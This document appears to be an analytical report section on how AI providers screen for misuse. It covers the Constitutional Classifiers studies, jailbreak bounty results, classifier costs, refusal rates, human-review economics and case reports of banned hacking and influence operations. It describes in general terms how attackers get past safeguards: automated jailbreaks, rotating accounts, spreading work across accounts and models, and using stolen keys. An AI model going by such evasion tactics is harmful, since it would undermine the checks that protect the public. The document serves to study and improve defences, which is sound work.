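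Trained refusals cost almost nothing to run because they are part of the model, but they are weak against a determined user. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested one of Anthropic's models with automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The model's training alone stopped only 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised that to 95%.

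### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025

The "constitution" in the paper's title is a plain-language list of what a classifier should block and allow. The one for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write many examples of both kinds and used them to train two classifiers, one that screens the customer's request and another that scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token whether the complete text will be harmful.

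Human attackers tested only an early prototype. The researchers invited 405 people to try to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody submitted a method that produced all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

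An improved version refused much less, raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It added 23.7% to the computing needed for inference. This version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the broader list of weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.7% of traffic.

The paper therefore does not show that one system can withstand thousands of hours of human attack without disrupting ordinary customers' use. The improved version's 95% success rate was measured against automated jailbreaks, which cannot adapt to a new defence as people can.

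### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper system on people and on real traffic. The system begins with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces internally while it writes. For one open-weight model, the researchers report that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

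The probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores. A false alarm from the probe uses only a little extra computing, because it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The threshold can therefore be low enough to catch doubtful cases.

In December 2025 the researchers ran the system alongside the live traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares this system with earlier versions the same team tested.

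| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Refusals per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 19 | 73 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 9 | 38 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 36 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 50 |

The new system's clearest gain is that it uses less compute. If the previous generation increased inference compute by 23.7%, as the improved 2025 version did, the new system would increase it by less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for the new system and 0.073% for the previous generation. That is a smaller drop than in their comparison with the 2025 paper, which reported a rate of 0.38%.

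The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight test questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods for the two-classifier version in the third row, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

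Both papers concern weapons that could kill many people. Most customers have no legitimate need for the forbidden information, so a filter can be strict without disrupting their work. Requests for help with fraud or hacking look much more like ordinary work, so a filter that gave the same protection against them would probably refuse more legitimate requests. Even the weapons filters burden some professions more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for general traffic.

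### Why screening gets cheaper

A classifier of this kind is a language model, usually a small one. It runs on the same kind of chips as the model it protects and benefits from the same software improvements. If screening costs 5% of inference spending, and the cost of inference falls tenfold while use rises tenfold, the provider's total spending on screening does not change.

That 5% rises as models get cheaper, unless the classifier's cost falls too. Suppose a classifier costs five cents per million tokens. That adds 5% to the cost of a model that takes $1 per million tokens to run, but 25% to the cost of one that takes 20 cents. Separate classifiers therefore add the largest percentage to the cost of the cheapest models, which high-volume fraudsters have most reason to use. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers caught more attacks, so a provider that shrinks the classifier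 to save money gives up some protection. A probe largely avoids this problem because it reuses computation from the model it protects.

Whether screening stays affordable also depends on why the price fell. Better software lowers the cost of running both the model and the classifier. If a provider instead cuts its profit margin, its revenue per request falls while the cost of screening stays the same.

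### Why human review does not

Falling token prices do not make human reviewers' time cheaper. The table is illustrative and assumes that the automated layers send one request in 100,000 to a reviewer, and that each reviewer finishes 20 cases a day at a cost of $400.

| | Before | After a tenfold fall in cost and a tenfold rise in use |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 100 million | 1 billion |
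| Inference cost per request | 1 cent | 0.1 cent |
| Total inference cost per day | $1 million | $1 million |
| Classifiers, at 5% of inference | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cases for human review per day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 50 | 500 |
| Cost of reviewers per day | $20,000 | $200,000 |

Review rises from 2% of the inference bill to 20%. If f is the share of requests that reach a person, h the cost of reviewing one and i the inference cost of a request, review costs

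f·h / i

as a share of inference spending. The number of requests cancels out. A tenfold fall in i therefore makes human review ten times as heavy a burden relative to inference, whether or not use grows.

A billion requests a day is a plausible assumption. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was serving more than two billion queries a day in 2025. At one flag per 100,000 queries, that volume would produce more than 20,000 flagged cases a day.

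If the provider in the example kept its original 50 reviewers, the backlog would grow by 9,000 cases a day. After a week it would reach 63,000, and a new case at the back of the queue would wait about two months. The provider could instead raise the threshold so that only one request in a million reached a person, but it would then miss some misuse that it used to catch.

Grouping requests by account would help more. If 10,000 flagged requests came from 500 accounts, a reviewer could judge each account once, with more context than any single request provides. Agents make such clusters more likely, since one job can produce thousands of requests. A model could also review flagged requests first and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. This works best if the model and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier together caught more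 attacks than two classifiers did, because the probe and classifier shared fewer errors.

Agents also put more honest customers in the human review queue. An agent that sends a request every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day. At one flag per 100,000 requests, its owner would be sent to human review about every 12 days without doing anything wrong. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the agent would be refused about four times a day, and each refusal could interrupt a long job. A provider that automatically banned people after a single flag would soon lose many of its best customers.

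### How providers catch misuse

Anthropic's abuse reports give some idea of how these layers perform outside tests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and its investigators had found them. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Much of the misuse was therefore preparation, which a provider can see before there is anything for the victim to notice.

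The most dangerous user in that group was hard to identify by the hacking techniques it used. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes this user, a Chinese state-sponsored operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in the operation, about as many as for dozens of users they rated medium risk and fewer than for several they rated low risk. The operation stood out because the attackers had built a system in which Claude carried out successive stages of an intrusion with little human direction. Anthropic has since been developing ways to detect such long, automated sequences.

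Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and describes several other clues. In one case, Anthropic removed an account that had written material for about 70 fake news websites. The sites looked independent but shared hosting, and their operator had registered the domains within ten weeks. The operator also asked Claude each time for the same data format, exact lengths and three or four links per article.

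In another case, investigators at the project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-run influence operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic removed the account and then built automated detection from its behaviour. The company's own systems had apparently not singled out the operation before the tip, even though it was producing propaganda every day.

Like the reports on scams and propaganda, these count only the misuse that the provider found, and not all of it. Anthropic chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and found that the share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

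Finding little misuse is also hard to interpret. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period. The models' safeguards may have worked, attackers may have had little access to such new models, or the company may have missed some misuse.

### Harm before the ban

Many of the users Anthropic banned had already done serious damage. The espionage group of 2025 had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, had taken more than a terabyte from one technology company. A lone French-speaking activist had gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

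Influence operations often did less harm before Anthropic stopped them, because a provider sees the writing before the public does. The network of fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most attracted little attention. The operation in the Central African Republic did reach an audience, because a radio station broadcast its material daily.

The clearest figures on delay come from cases involving stolen API keys. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. This misuse is hard to spot because it appears under a legitimate customer's name, mixed with that customer's own requests.

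Hacking can be much faster than that. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so only an automatic block would have acted in time.

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now uses such blocks on its most capable models to stop clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Activities that both attackers and defenders need go through the verification programme described in the previous section, so these more ambiguous cases are handled by identity checks and later review rather than instant refusal.

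### Does monitoring deter misuse?

Rescorla doubts that a provider can stop skilled users. He calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and describes an arms race in which researchers keep finding new ways past them. Requests and answers are difficult to check against a policy because they can take any form, and a model's response to the same request can vary. He thinks jailbreaking will not become hard in the near future, even in the best case.

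His other argument, that skilled users can turn to open-weight models, does not depend on that race. Altered versions that no longer refuse requests are already widely available. He argues that safeguards, at best, force well-funded attackers to supply their own computing power and accept somewhat worse results.

Monitoring can hinder misuse without catching every harmful request, because a user's chance of being detected grows with each one. If each harmful request has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to detection, independently of the others, a user who makes ten has a 1% chance of being detected. At 1,000 requests the chance is 63%, and at 10,000 it is more than 99.99%. Monitoring is therefore much better at catching fraud rings and automated intrusions, which need many requests, than someone who wants one dangerous answer. Lower token prices can also help the provider, because attackers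 who make more attempts are more likely to be detected.

Real requests are not independent, so a classifier that misses one may miss a thousand like it. If attackers spread the work over many accounts, each ban removes only a small part of the operation, although the expected number of alarms does not fall. In the copying campaign against Claude, 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If each exchange had the same one-in-1,000 chance of setting off an alarm, about half the accounts would have set one off, and the rest would have continued unless the provider linked the accounts to each other. Attackers can also split harmful work across requests and models so that no single provider sees all of it.

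Attackers' behaviour suggests that they find bans a nuisance but are willing to put up with them. Anthropic found influence operators rotating accounts and using foreign phone numbers and intermediaries to reach Claude, which they probably wouldn't have done if detection didn't hinder them. They kept returning to a monitored service even though open-weight models were available, so Claude was apparently worth the trouble, and losing access to it would set them back somewhat. Nobody has measured how many other people gave up or never tried.

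Rescorla's argument is strongest when the attacker has the skill and money to run an open model that is good enough for the job. Monitoring is most useful against people who lack that skill, need a leading model or have to make thousands of requests. It should work best against long intrusions that use leading hosted models, if the automated layers act within hours.

### Anthropic's release pause

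In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the essay, and Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) also reports the pause.

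Amodei announced a separate training delay in the same essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company will put off training the model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted this. The length of the release pause, by contrast, depends on the classifiers.

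The pause is a reason to be cautious about the low error rates in the 2026 classifier paper. Those results are for weapons questions put to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a filter adequate for that model may be inadequate for one whose answers could do more harm when the filter misses them. Amodei's statement is fairly credible evidence of a weakness, since the company gains little by admitting it and described its delays as costly.

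The pause shuts out honest customers as well as attackers, as the brief export controls on Mythos and Fable did. It does not affect models already on sale. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could help check whether the classifiers have improved enough. Otherwise, that judgement would be left to a company that loses sales for as long as the pause lasts.
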